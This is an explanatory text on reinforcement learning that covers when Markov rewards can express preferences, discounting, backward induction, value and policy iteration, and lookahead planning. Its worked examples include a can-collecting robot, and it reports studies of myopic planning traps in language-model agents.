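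An agent that dislikes variable results may need its state to record past rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two random rewards are equally likely and the agent maximises its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. If the state doesn't record the first reward, a policy that depends only on the state can't reliably choose the opposite. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state.

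The repair makes the right policy optimal, but it can't reproduce all of the agent's preferences. The agent prefers a guaranteed 2 to a guaranteed 0. It also prefers a guaranteed 0 to a coin toss between 2 and 0, which has a mean of 1, a variance of 1 and a score of −2. These preferences violate independence, which any ranking by expected sums of rewards satisfies, however much the state contains.

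### Two rooms and two chores

Before anyone had found these conditions, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov reward functions, which can depend on the state, the action and the next state but not on earlier history, cannot express some simple tasks. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever rewards she sets. Alice can describe the task as a list of acceptable policies. Her reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies share the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value.

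Their smallest counterexample has two states and two actions. In a concrete version, a robot alternates between rooms X and Y, starting in X, and either vacuums or dusts on each visit. The owner wants one room vacuumed and the other dusted, but doesn't mind which. The rewards for vacuuming and dusting are a and b in X, and c and d in Y.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return from the first two visits |
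|---|---|---|
| vacuum X, dust Y | yes | a + γd |
| dust X, vacuum Y | yes | b + γc |
| vacuum both | no | a + γc |
| dust both | no | b + γd |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest return, both unacceptable ones must have it too, because their returns have the same sum and neither can exceed the highest. Later rounds only repeat the first, so the same is true of the full returns. Whatever values of a, b, c, d and γ Alice uses to make both acceptable policies optimal, a robot that maximises its return may just as well vacuum both rooms.

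This follows from the Bellman equation, in which the value of dusting in Y is d plus γ times the value of being back in X. Neither part depends on what the robot did in X before. Of the five axioms, the task violates the one about time. The owner prefers dusting in Y after the robot has vacuumed X, but prefers vacuuming there after it has dusted X. Changing the first step reverses the preference, whereas under the axiom it could only shrink.

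Recording the last chore in the state fixes this completely. Alice can then give a reward of 1 when the robot switches chores, and 0 when it repeats a chore or is on its first visit. The acceptable policies earn 1 on every visit after the first, and the unacceptable ones earn nothing. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is. No reward function can express this task if the state is only the agent's position, but one can if the state also includes the last move.

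Sometimes it is enough for every acceptable policy to have a higher value than every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable policies differ in value. Suppose the owner wants at least one of the two rooms vacuumed. Three of the four policies are then acceptable, and by the same sums as before, Alice can't give all three the same value without also giving it to "dust both". But if she gives 1 for vacuuming and 0 for dusting, the acceptable policies return 1 + γ, 1 and γ over the first two visits, and dusting both returns 0. All three acceptable policies therefore have a higher value than dusting both for any γ above 0.

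In another of their counterexamples, the agent never reaches the second state. For the robot, this would mean always staying in room X, while the owner insists on a policy that would dust Y if the robot ever got there. The reward function can't favour this policy over one that would vacuum Y, because the two always earn the same rewards. The owner breaks Bowling and colleagues' assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce, which is separate from the five axioms. Adding information to the state doesn't help, because no history contains a visit to Y.

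To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues tested random lists of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function, and fewer tasks had one as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that, given a finite environment and a task, returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

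### The cliff

Pitis found a different obstacle, in preferences that look perfectly sensible. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, a middle or a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Its utilities include these:

| Course | Utility |
|---|---|
| stay on the low path | 100 |
| stay on the high path | 50 |
| stay on the middle path | 0 |
| from the middle path, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
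| stay on the middle path for one step, then jump | 70 |
| from the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| stay on the high path for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

Suppose the state is just the agent's path, and γ is the same at every step. One step on the middle path followed by a course worth 80 makes a course worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ at each step, and over an endless walk the discounted differences add up to (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ) = 10. Under these rewards, staying on the middle path is therefore worth 10 more than staying on the high path, whatever γ is, but the agent values it at 50 less.

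The conflict comes from assuming a constant discount factor, and it disappears if γ can depend on the state and action. Pitis gives a step along the high path a reward of 25 and a weight of 0.5 on everything after it. Delaying the descent by one step is then worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a weight of 0.875, so delaying by one step is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70 and staying forever is worth 0. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues covers this case because their γ(t) can also vary from step to step.

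A constant γ can work if the state is larger. Each step along the high path should multiply all later rewards by 0.5. With γ = 0.9, discounting multiplies them by 0.9, so the reward function has to supply a further factor of 0.5/0.9. If the state records how many steps the agent has spent on the high and middle paths, the reward function can scale every later reward accordingly, but there are then infinitely many states instead of three.

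The problem doesn't affect an agent that finds the best policy. Pitis proves that for any constant γ below 1, including γ = 0, some reward function gives the right best policy and the right value for it. When γ = 0, the rewards themselves have to include all future value. With γ = 0.9, the reward is −2 for a step along the middle path and −3 for one along the high path. The agent correctly jumps down as soon as it can, and only its ranking of inferior policies is wrong. Pitis thinks this could be serious, because an agent in a complicated world may never find the best policy and has to choose among inferior ones.

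### A multiplier on later rewards

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result by a shorter route. To the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern they add only *memorylessness*: when an agent in a given state compares two ways of continuing, its preference does not depend on how it got there. One might expect this to produce ordinary sums of rewards. Instead it gives every step t two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t):

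u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t) · u(A).

Unlike a discount factor, the multiplier may be greater than 1. Suppose opening a second shop doubles all of a firm's later profits, so m = 2 for that step. Next season will bring a profit of either 3 or 1 per shop. The firm prefers 3 whether it has one shop or two, so its preferences are memoryless.

To remove the multiplier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which the firm violates. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the second shop opens, and the firm can have the good season in one case and the bad season in the other. Additivity requires the firm to be indifferent about which case gets the good season. But the later profits in the two cases add up to 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 if the good season comes with two shops, and 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 if it comes with one, so the firm strongly prefers the good season with two shops.

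If the state includes the number of shops, rewards can again be added without a multiplier. A good season is worth 6 in the two-shop state and 3 in the one-shop state. If the firm could keep doubling, the state would need a count with no upper limit. For preferences that aren't even memoryless, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise suggest adding more of the past to the state.

A multiplier above 1 may seem bound to make the total infinite, but Pitis has a variant of the cliff in which it doesn't. A step along the high path still earns 25, but it now multiplies everything afterwards by 1.2, and half of the time the agent trips and slides down to the middle path, from where it can jump to the low path for a utility of 80. If U is the utility of trying to stay on the high path, then

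U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80),

which gives U = 182.5. An agent that could stay on the high path forever would have an infinite total, but this one will almost certainly trip at some point.

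## How agents plan over several steps

Suppose the can-collecting robot will run for ten more steps and then go out of service. For each step it needs one action for a high battery and one for a low battery, which makes 6 combinations per step and 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible schedules. A planner could evaluate every schedule and keep the best, but backward induction finds the same answer with 50 short calculations.

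### Backward induction

The method starts at the last step, where there is no future to consider, so the best action is the horizon-zero action. The robot searches when its battery is high, for a reward of 3, and waits when it is low, for a reward of 1. The planner then moves back one step and adds the average value of the possible next states to each immediate reward, using the 3 and the 1 as the values of those states. It then moves back another step and repeats this with the new values.

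Write Vₙ(s) for the highest expected return from state s with n steps left, and set V₀ to 0. Without discounting, the rule is

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′) ], with the sum over all s′.

This is the Bellman equation with a choice of the best action in place of a fixed policy. For the robot it gives these totals:

| Steps left | High: search | High: wait | Low: search | Low: wait | Low: recharge |
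|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The value of a high or low battery is the largest number in its half of the row. These values are 3 and 1 with one step left, 5 and 3 with two, and 7 and 5 with three. With two steps left, the best choice on a low battery changes from waiting to recharging. The choices then stay the same, and each further step adds 2 to both values. With ten steps left, a high battery is worth 21 and a low one 19. Over the same ten steps, the horizon-zero robot's expected total reward is about 14 if it starts with a high battery and 10 if it starts with a low one.

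The best schedule depends on how many steps remain. At the last step, even a far-sighted robot with a low battery waits rather than recharging, because it would never use the charge.

The method can ignore almost all of the 60 million schedules because of the Markov property. A robot with a high battery and nine steps left has the same best continuation however it got there, so the planner works out that continuation once and discards the others. Each action in each state can lead to up to S next states, so with S states, A actions and N steps, the planner does at most N × A × S² multiplications, and doubling the number of steps doubles the work.

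The number of states is the harder limit. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the situation, there are more than a billion states, and backward induction has to visit all of them at every step.

The robot's solution also depends on the numbers in its model. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* lets users change them in an interactive version. With its basic settings, the best policy is the same as the one found here, which is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. If a rescue carries no penalty, searching on a low battery becomes as good as recharging, and raising a transition probability to 0.9 makes searching the best action in both states.

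### When there is no last step

Backward induction has nowhere to start if the robot runs indefinitely. Value iteration starts anyway, from an arbitrary guess such as 0 for every state. It applies the same rule with γ in front of the sum, puts the results back into the right-hand side, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. With γ = 0.9, the robot's values develop like this:

| Sweeps | High | Low |
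|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 6.38 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 13.85 | 11.78 |
| 50 | 20.59 | 18.52 |
| 100 | 20.69 | 18.62 |

After n sweeps, the numbers are the discounted values for a robot with n steps left. Each sweep takes at most A × S² multiplications. It shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, because the only errors on the right-hand side are in the old values, which are multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps are enough to make the error ten times smaller, but at γ = 0.99 it can take 230.

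Value estimates can favour the right actions long before they are accurate. After one sweep the values are 3 and 1, which are far too low, but they already favour recharging on a low battery. Recharging scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while waiting scores 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

Policy iteration, which Howard published in 1960, works on the policy directly. It calculates the values of a starting policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until no switch helps. If the starting policy is the horizon-zero one, the robot waits forever on a low battery, which makes that state worth 10. A high battery is worth H = 3 + 0.9 × (H + 10)/2, which gives 13.64. Recharging on a low battery is then worth 0.9 × 13.64 = 12.27, more than the 10 from waiting, so the robot switches to recharging. Under the new policy, a high battery is worth 20.69 and a low battery 18.62, and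 no further switch improves it.

| Policy, at γ = 0.9 | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| horizon-zero: search, then wait | 13.64 | 10 |
| best: search, then recharge | 20.69 | 18.62 |

Each round of policy iteration requires solving a system of S equations, which takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration, but a few rounds are often enough.

The earlier comparison of the two policies showed that, for a robot that runs indefinitely, recharging is better than waiting when γ is above 0.4. If the robot is about to go out of service, γ must be higher because the robot has less time to use the charge. With two steps left, recharging is better only if 3γ > 1 + γ, which means γ must be above 0.5. The threshold is about 0.414 with three steps left and about 0.403 with four.

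### Looking a few steps ahead

All of these methods calculate a value for every state, which is impossible in a game like Go. Lookahead considers only the states that the agent could reach from its present one within a few steps. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, define an h-step version. The agent finds the plan with the highest expected value of

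Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₕ + γʰv(Sₜ₊ₕ)

and takes the first action of that plan. Here v is an estimate of how much the state at the end of the plan is worth. The number h includes the present reward, so an agent with h = 1 and v = 0 everywhere is a horizon-zero agent. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, combined a learned v with an approximate search over many steps.

The obvious way to search is to try every sequence of actions. If nothing is random, looking h steps ahead with A possible actions means trying Aʰ sequences. On a ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves, looking ten steps ahead means trying 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences. But the grid has only 100 squares, so most of the search revisits the same squares. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, avoid this repetition by first listing the states the agent can reach at each step and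 then running backward induction on that list. On the grid, this takes at most 10 × 100 × 4 = 4,000 calculations. The reduction disappears when different sequences rarely lead to the same state.

They also study an agent that improves its value estimates as it acts. They bound the number of episodes in which it does noticeably worse than the best policy, and this bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/h. Deeper lookahead therefore reduces trial and error but requires more computation for each decision.

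How good are the resulting decisions when v is only an estimate? Suppose v is wrong by at most ε in every state. It enters the calculation with a weight of γʰ, so the estimated total for each first action is wrong by at most γʰε. The chosen action may look better than it is by that amount, and the truly best action may look worse by the same amount, so one choice costs the agent at most 2γʰε. It could make a mistake of this size at every step. Adding up the discounted losses gives an upper bound on how far the agent's policy can fall short of the best one:

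2γʰε / (1 − γ).

Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the bound by γ, and reducing the error in v reduces the bound in proportion. The bound is a worst case, and the robot does much better. For example, suppose its v assigns 19.66 to both battery levels, which is wrong by about 1.03 for each. Adding the same number to every option doesn't change their order, so with h = 1 the robot behaves like a horizon-zero robot and loses 8.62 on a low battery, while the bound is 18.6. With h = 2, the robot recharges and loses nothing, but the bound is still 16.8 and doesn't fall below 1 until h = 29.

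An agent's choices depend on the differences between the values of states, so an error that is the same for every state does not change those choices once the agent looks far enough ahead to detect the differences.

### Planning afresh at every step

After taking the first action of its plan, an agent can either carry out the rest or make a new plan from the state it has reached. Engineers call the second approach model predictive control and have used it for decades to run chemical plants. The agent plans h steps ahead, acts once, observes the result, then repeats the process. It has to plan at every step, but only for situations that occur, and it can respond to surprises. If a search leaves the robot's battery high when the agent expected it to be low, the new plan starts from a high battery.

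An agent can postpone something forever because the window of steps it considers moves forward with it. Suppose an agent lives for 100 steps. At each step it can consume, for a reward of 1, or invest, for a reward of 0. After investing, it can harvest on the next step for a reward of 2.5, but it then receives no further rewards. The best policy is to consume for 98 steps, invest on the 99th and harvest on the 100th, for a total reward of 100.5.

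Now let the agent always plan three steps, with v = 0 at the end of the plan and no allowance for the date on which it will stop. It compares:

| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| consume, consume, consume | 3 |
| consume, invest, harvest | 3.5 |
| invest, harvest, nothing | 2.5 |

The second plan is the best, so the agent consumes now and plans to invest on the next step. But by then its planning window has moved forward one step, so it faces the same three plans and consumes again. It postpones investing for all 100 steps and ends up with 100, the same as a horizon-zero agent.

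The loss here is only 0.5, but it grows with the reward for harvesting. If that reward were 50, the agent would still prefer to consume first, because 1 + 0 + 50 is more than 0 + 50 + 0. It would again finish with 100, while the best policy would earn 98 + 50 = 148.

The agent would have done worse by carrying out its first plan. With a harvest of 2.5, it would have invested on step 2, harvested on step 3 and had no income for the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 3.5. By replanning, it gives up half a unit but avoids a much larger loss.

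An agent that plans only two steps does even worse. It compares 1 + 1 = 2 with 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, invests immediately and ends up with 2.5 in total. This is 97.5 less than it would get by planning one step, because its two-step plan includes the harvest but not the lost income that follows.

Both failures come from setting v to 0 at the end of the plan, which treats an agent that still has an income as no better off than one that has lost it. After the first three-step window, 97 steps remain. An agent that can still consume and invest then has a future worth 97.5, while one that has harvested has a future worth 0. If v included these values and accounted for the final date, the agent would choose correctly with any number of steps of lookahead. Alternatively, the agent could shrink the window as the end approached. A three-step planner would then consider only two steps on step 99, and would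 invest.

### How much lookahead is enough

Good estimates of v can replace much lookahead, and in many problems even crude estimates are good enough. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined 155 environments that researchers use to test learning programs: 67 based on Atari video games, 55 on levels of newer computer-generated games and 33 on small grid worlds. None of them involves chance. The researchers listed every reachable state in each, sometimes tens of millions, to calculate the best policy exactly.

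They then calculated the value of each action under a policy that acts at random, and tested whether an agent would act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. It would in 104 of the 155 environments. This result also helped predict where PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, would succeed. It found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

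An agent of this kind looks only one step ahead, but it is far from being a horizon-zero agent. The value of an action under the random policy is the immediate reward plus everything the agent would collect if it behaved randomly from then on. The robot shows the difference. With γ = 0.9, random behaviour makes a high battery worth 15.16 and a low one 13.01, which gives these scores on a low battery:

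| Action | Immediate reward | Score if all later actions are random |
|---|---|---|
| search | 0 | 12.68 |
| wait | 1 | 12.71 |
| recharge | 0 | 13.65 |

On a low battery, recharging scores highest because a full battery is useful even to a robot that wastes much of it. On a high battery, searching scores higher than waiting. The robot therefore follows the best policy in both states, even though its scores are far below that policy's values of 20.69 and 18.62.

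An agent that estimates future rewards by assuming it will act randomly undervalues positions where it must choose well to get a high reward. For example, if one path leads to a ledge, where one action brings 10 and the other −20, and another path leads to a field, where every action brings 1, the agent expects −5 from the ledge and chooses the field. If it looks one step further before assuming randomness, it sees that it can pick the 10.

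Laidlaw and colleagues measured k, the number of steps an agent must plan to act optimally if it assumes that it will act randomly afterwards. They compared k with W, the number of steps it must plan if it ignores all reward after the end of its plan. Both numbers include the present step, so W = 1 means that a horizon-zero agent is optimal.

| Environment | Length in steps | k | W |
|---|---|---|---|
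| Maze, an easy level | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Pong | 50 | 13 | 25 |
| Freeway | 50 | 1 | 44 |
| Maze, a level that is hard to explore | 100 | 1 | 76 |
| Breakout | 200 | 105 | 108 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. An agent that ignored reward beyond its plan would have to plan 44 steps at a time, while one that estimates this later reward from random play needs to plan only one. Breakout, played over 200 steps, needs a long plan in both cases.

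A small k doesn't always make a problem easy, because an agent that learns by trial and error must estimate the random policy's values from samples. For example, a lock might open only after one particular sequence of 20 choices between two buttons. The right first button has a higher value under random play than the wrong one, so k = 1. But even after the right first press, random presses open the lock only once in 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, attempts, and until the lock first opens, the agent has no evidence of which button is better.

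To take this into account, the study defines an *effective horizon* that differs from the 1/(1 − γ) of discounted problems. It rests on a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playthroughs to the end of the episode, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions and T steps in an episode, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total, which equals T² × Aᴴ if

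H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H at which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With four actions, k = 1 and m = 64, H is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. Solving a 50-step episode then takes 50² × 4⁴ = 640,000 steps of experience, whereas the number of possible action sequences, 4⁵⁰, has 31 digits.

Delaying rewards does not necessarily increase H. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct action, either immediately or all at once at the end of the episode. The total return from each random playthrough is the same in both cases, so the algorithm needs the same number of playthroughs. But an agent that ignores reward beyond its plan needs to plan only one step in the first case and the entire episode in the second.

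The count of 104 applies to shortened games, mostly of 10 to 100 steps, because longer ones had too many states to list. There is some evidence that the pattern extends to longer games. Across seven full-length Atari games, the simple algorithm with k = 1 beat both PPO and DQN (another standard learning algorithm) in two games, and beat at least one of those algorithms in three more.

The pattern also holds when chance affects what happens. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) changed the 155 environments so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, choosing the actions with the highest values under the random policy still achieved a return at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest.

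### When planning less far ahead works better

So far we have assumed that the agent has a correct model of its environment. Usually it has to estimate the model from limited experience, and errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. If each predicted step has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten steps of a ten-step prediction will be right only about 60% of the time. The further ahead the agent plans, the less reliable the predictions it has to use.

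*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) analyses this trade-off by varying the discount factor γ an agent uses for planning. The analysis starts from the fact that in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stops changing once γ passes a threshold called the *Blackwell discount factor*. For the can-collecting robot this threshold is 0.4, so a robot with a correct model gains nothing by planning with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.5.

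The loss from planning with a lower γ and an estimated model is at most the sum of two parts, bias and variance. The *bias* is what the agent would lose by using the lower γ even if its model were correct. The *variance* is the additional loss caused by errors in the model. Lowering γ tends to increase the bias, but it can reduce the variance by enough to make up for it. With more data, the model improves and the variance shrinks towards zero, so there is less reason to plan less far ahead.

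Lefebvre and Durand are particularly interested in agents that cannot fully observe their state. They generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each, then merged states to leave the agent with only eight, six, four, two or one possible observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. With only one possible observation, γ = 0 was sufficient because the agent could no longer distinguish between the situations its actions led to.

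They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard test in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or 500 steps have passed. They trained ten agents for each combination of five discount factors, from 0 to 0.98, and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest discount factor gave the best results. With moderate noise, some lower discount factors did better than the highest, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

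The comparison covers one task with five settings, and the theoretical bounds depend on the true model, which the agent doesn't have, so neither gives a rule for choosing γ in practice. The comparison also measures every agent by how long it keeps the pole up, whatever discount factor it used in training. A designer who lowers γ because agents trained with a short horizon sometimes collect more later reward still cares about later rewards.

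## What is lost by ignoring future rewards

A horizon-zero agent gets the largest immediate reward at every step, so by its own standard it loses nothing. A loss appears only when someone who cares about later rewards judges the agent. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a child who eats candy before bed. This is the best choice with a discount factor (γ) of 0, but the child's parent also counts a bad night and a fussy next day, and so judges it with a higher γ. In the calculations below, γ is the weight that whoever judges the agent, like the parent here, gives to later rewards. The loss is the gap between the highest possible return and the return the agent gets.

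### Losing access to later rewards

An action with a high immediate reward can leave the agent in a state from which it can no longer reach larger rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, Rmax, the resulting loss is bounded.

Write v\*(s) for the value of state s under the best policy. On the first step, the best policy can't collect more than the horizon-zero policy, because π₀ takes the action with the largest immediate reward. On each later step it collects at most Rmax, and the weights on those steps add up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). Therefore

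v\*(s) ≤ r(s, π₀(s)) + γRmax/(1 − γ).

The horizon-zero policy collects r(s, π₀(s)) on the first step and at least 0 on every later one, so vπ₀(s) ≥ r(s, π₀(s)). Subtracting gives

v\*(s) − vπ₀(s) ≤ γRmax/(1 − γ).

With Rmax = 1, the largest possible loss is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

An example with two actions can come arbitrarily close to this limit. From the starting state, going left gives a reward of 0.01 and leads to a state that gives 0 forever. Going right gives 0 and leads to a state that gives 1 at every step forever. A horizon-zero agent goes left because 0.01 is the larger immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent loses 8.99. Reducing the reward for going left to 0.001 raises the loss to 8.999. If that reward is 0, the two actions tie on immediate reward, and a horizon-zero agent that happens to go left loses the full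 9.

In most problems, the loss is smaller than this worst case. The can-collecting robot's expected rewards lie between 0 and 3, so at γ = 0.9 it could lose up to 27, but it actually loses 8.62 on a low battery.

An agent can also lose a great deal without making an irreversible mistake. In the simulation by Lamont and colleagues, the agent could stop taking a reward of 4 per step at any time and start on the six steps that lead to a reward of 1,000. The myopic agent made the same small mistake at every step and earned 792 over 200 steps, while the far-sighted agent earned 33,000.

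A little foresight may not be enough to avoid such losses. Denis describes an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward ε per step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. For an agent with discount factor γ, staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1 − γ), so it walks only if γᴴ is greater than ε. For ε = 0.01, that requires a γ above 0.63 if the walk takes 10 steps, above 0.91 if it takes 50 and above 0.95 if it takes 100. Denis calls every γ below this threshold myopic, and notes that practitioners mostly pick values around 0.9 without giving a reason. If the walk takes 50 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 would stay put, like a horizon-zero agent. Evaluated with γ = 0.99, staying is worth 1 and walking is worth 60.5.

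### The same trap in language-model agents

Many AI agents use a language model, a program trained to predict text, to reason about their situation and pick one action at a time. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) argues that this reasoning often amounts to a step-wise greedy policy, in which the agent scores each available action by how promising it looks now and takes the highest-scoring one.

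They prove that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad, using almost the same trap as above. Suppose the agent scores action a higher than action b. Both actions give an immediate reward of 0. The next reward is also 0 after a, but it is M after b. The agent takes a and receives no reward. Since M can be arbitrarily large, the loss has no upper limit. This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which assumes a maximum reward.

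The agent in the proof differs slightly from a horizon-zero agent. The two actions have the same immediate reward, so a horizon-zero agent could take either, but the agent in the proof takes a because of the score. The proof starts with a score and then constructs an environment where that score leads to the wrong choice, so it shows that no single score works in every environment. A score can still work well in the agent's actual environment, and correct long-run values always do.

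Considering more candidates does not help if the same scores rank them. Beam search, a common method, keeps the B partial plans with the highest scores so far. Wang and colleagues make it fail by adding B + 1 useless actions that all score higher than the good one, so the search drops the good action on the first step. Looking one step ahead solves both problems, because the agent then sees the reward M.

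Longer lookahead fails in turn if the important rewards are further away. Take an agent that adds up the next k rewards, including the present one, and breaks ties by a misleading score. If each important reward comes one step too late for it to count, the agent's total loss over an episode of H steps can reach

Rmax × (H − 1)/(k + 1),

with the fraction rounded down to a whole number. Over 100 steps, this is 49 times Rmax for k = 1, 19 times for k = 4 and 9 times for k = 9.

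These are worst cases. Wang and colleagues tested how often agents fall into traps in practice. They had language models answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of links between people, places and other things. The agent starts from something the question mentions and follows links to find the answer. Every graph contained at least one path to the answer, so a failure came from the agent's choices rather than missing facts. The default model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024.

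The researchers looked for *myopic traps* among the possible first steps. A step counted as a trap if it ranked near the top by its immediate score, but made the answer unreachable or much further away than another available step would have. They identified the traps from the graph and the scores alone, before any agent made a choice. Then they compared four ways of choosing:

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
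|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The lookahead agent simulated two steps for each action. FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 possible continuations of up to three steps, scores each continuation as a whole, and credits the result to the actions that led there. It then takes one action and plans again. Beam search, which kept eight partial paths, chose traps even more often than the single-step method.

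The methods' performance depended heavily on the first step. They all performed equally well when the researchers made them start with a correct step, and all failed when made to start with a trap.

Lookahead also led to more correct answers. On the hardest of three question sets, agents answered an average of 59.8% of questions correctly with single-step choice, 66.5% with lookahead and 71.8% with FLARE, across four models and two agent designs. LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of the six combinations of question set and agent design.

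An agent does not necessarily have to search ahead when it chooses an action. In a test with household tasks in a text-based simulation, FLARE, which searches ahead, raised the success rate of a step-by-step agent from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent that had learned to think before acting through reinforcement learning reached 77.4%, apparently because training had taught it to take later consequences into account.

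### Do stronger models fall into the trap?

The strongest model in those experiments was GPT-4o, also from 2024. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six puzzle games played by clicking and dragging on a screen. In two of the games, a move that looks like progress can make the puzzle unsolvable without warning. GPT-6-Astra completed 15 of the 16 sets of levels, while seven of the ten general-purpose models completed no set above medium difficulty.

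Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to the same weakness: the agents judge a move by its visible progress and not by the options it leaves open. For example, they fill spaces they will need later. When the researchers told the agents that a board was lost, the agents started again, but most built another dead end. Reminding them of their failed attempt didn't remove the problem.

However, dead ends alone don't explain the difference between people and models. The human player in the study solved everything, yet hit a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at levels of one game, compared with 173 of 439 for the agents. The human noticed the dead ends and tried again, while the agents mostly treated them as missed clicks.

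A longer test, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), also gave mixed results. Twelve models ran a simulated startup for a year, hiring staff and choosing contracts. Only three consistently finished with more than their starting capital of $200,000, although the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. Running a firm takes many skills besides foresight, so these results are weaker evidence about myopia than the puzzle results.

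The trap rates for LLaMA 3.1 8B therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of language models in general. The best 2026 models avoid or escape most of these traps, at least in puzzles, but many weaker models from the same year don't.

### Never paying for information

A horizon-zero agent can lose future rewards even when every option stays open. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between two options. The first always gives a reward of 0.6. The second either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent considers both equally likely. The second option's expected reward is therefore 0.5, so the agent chooses the first. This teaches it nothing about the second option, so it makes the same choice at every step and never learns whether the second option gives 1.

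A single trial would show which option is better. If the untested option gives a reward of 1, the agent can stay with it, and if it gives 0, the agent can go back to the option that gives 0.6. From the second step on, the agent would get 1 or 0.6 with equal chances, or 0.8 on average. Compared with always choosing the known option, the trial lowers the expected reward by 0.1 on the first step and raises it by 0.2 on every later one.

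Two periods are enough to make this worthwhile. Without discounting, trying the unknown option first brings 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and taking the certain one twice brings 1.2. If the choice continues forever, the trial pays off when

0.5 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ) > 0.6/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.5 + 0.3γ > 0.6, so γ must be greater than 1/3. At γ = 0.9, the trial is worth 7.7 and the safe policy is worth 6, so the horizon-zero agent loses 1.7.

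This becomes an ordinary MDP if the state includes what the agent knows. There are then three states: "untested", "known to pay 1" and "known to pay 0". A trial moves the agent from "untested" to one of the other two, and a horizon-zero agent ignores the value of the state it reaches.

Such an agent still learns from the options it tries, but it never gives up immediate reward to gain information. If it thought the untested option had a 70% chance of yielding a reward of 1, it would try that option for the expected 0.7 and then use the result correctly.

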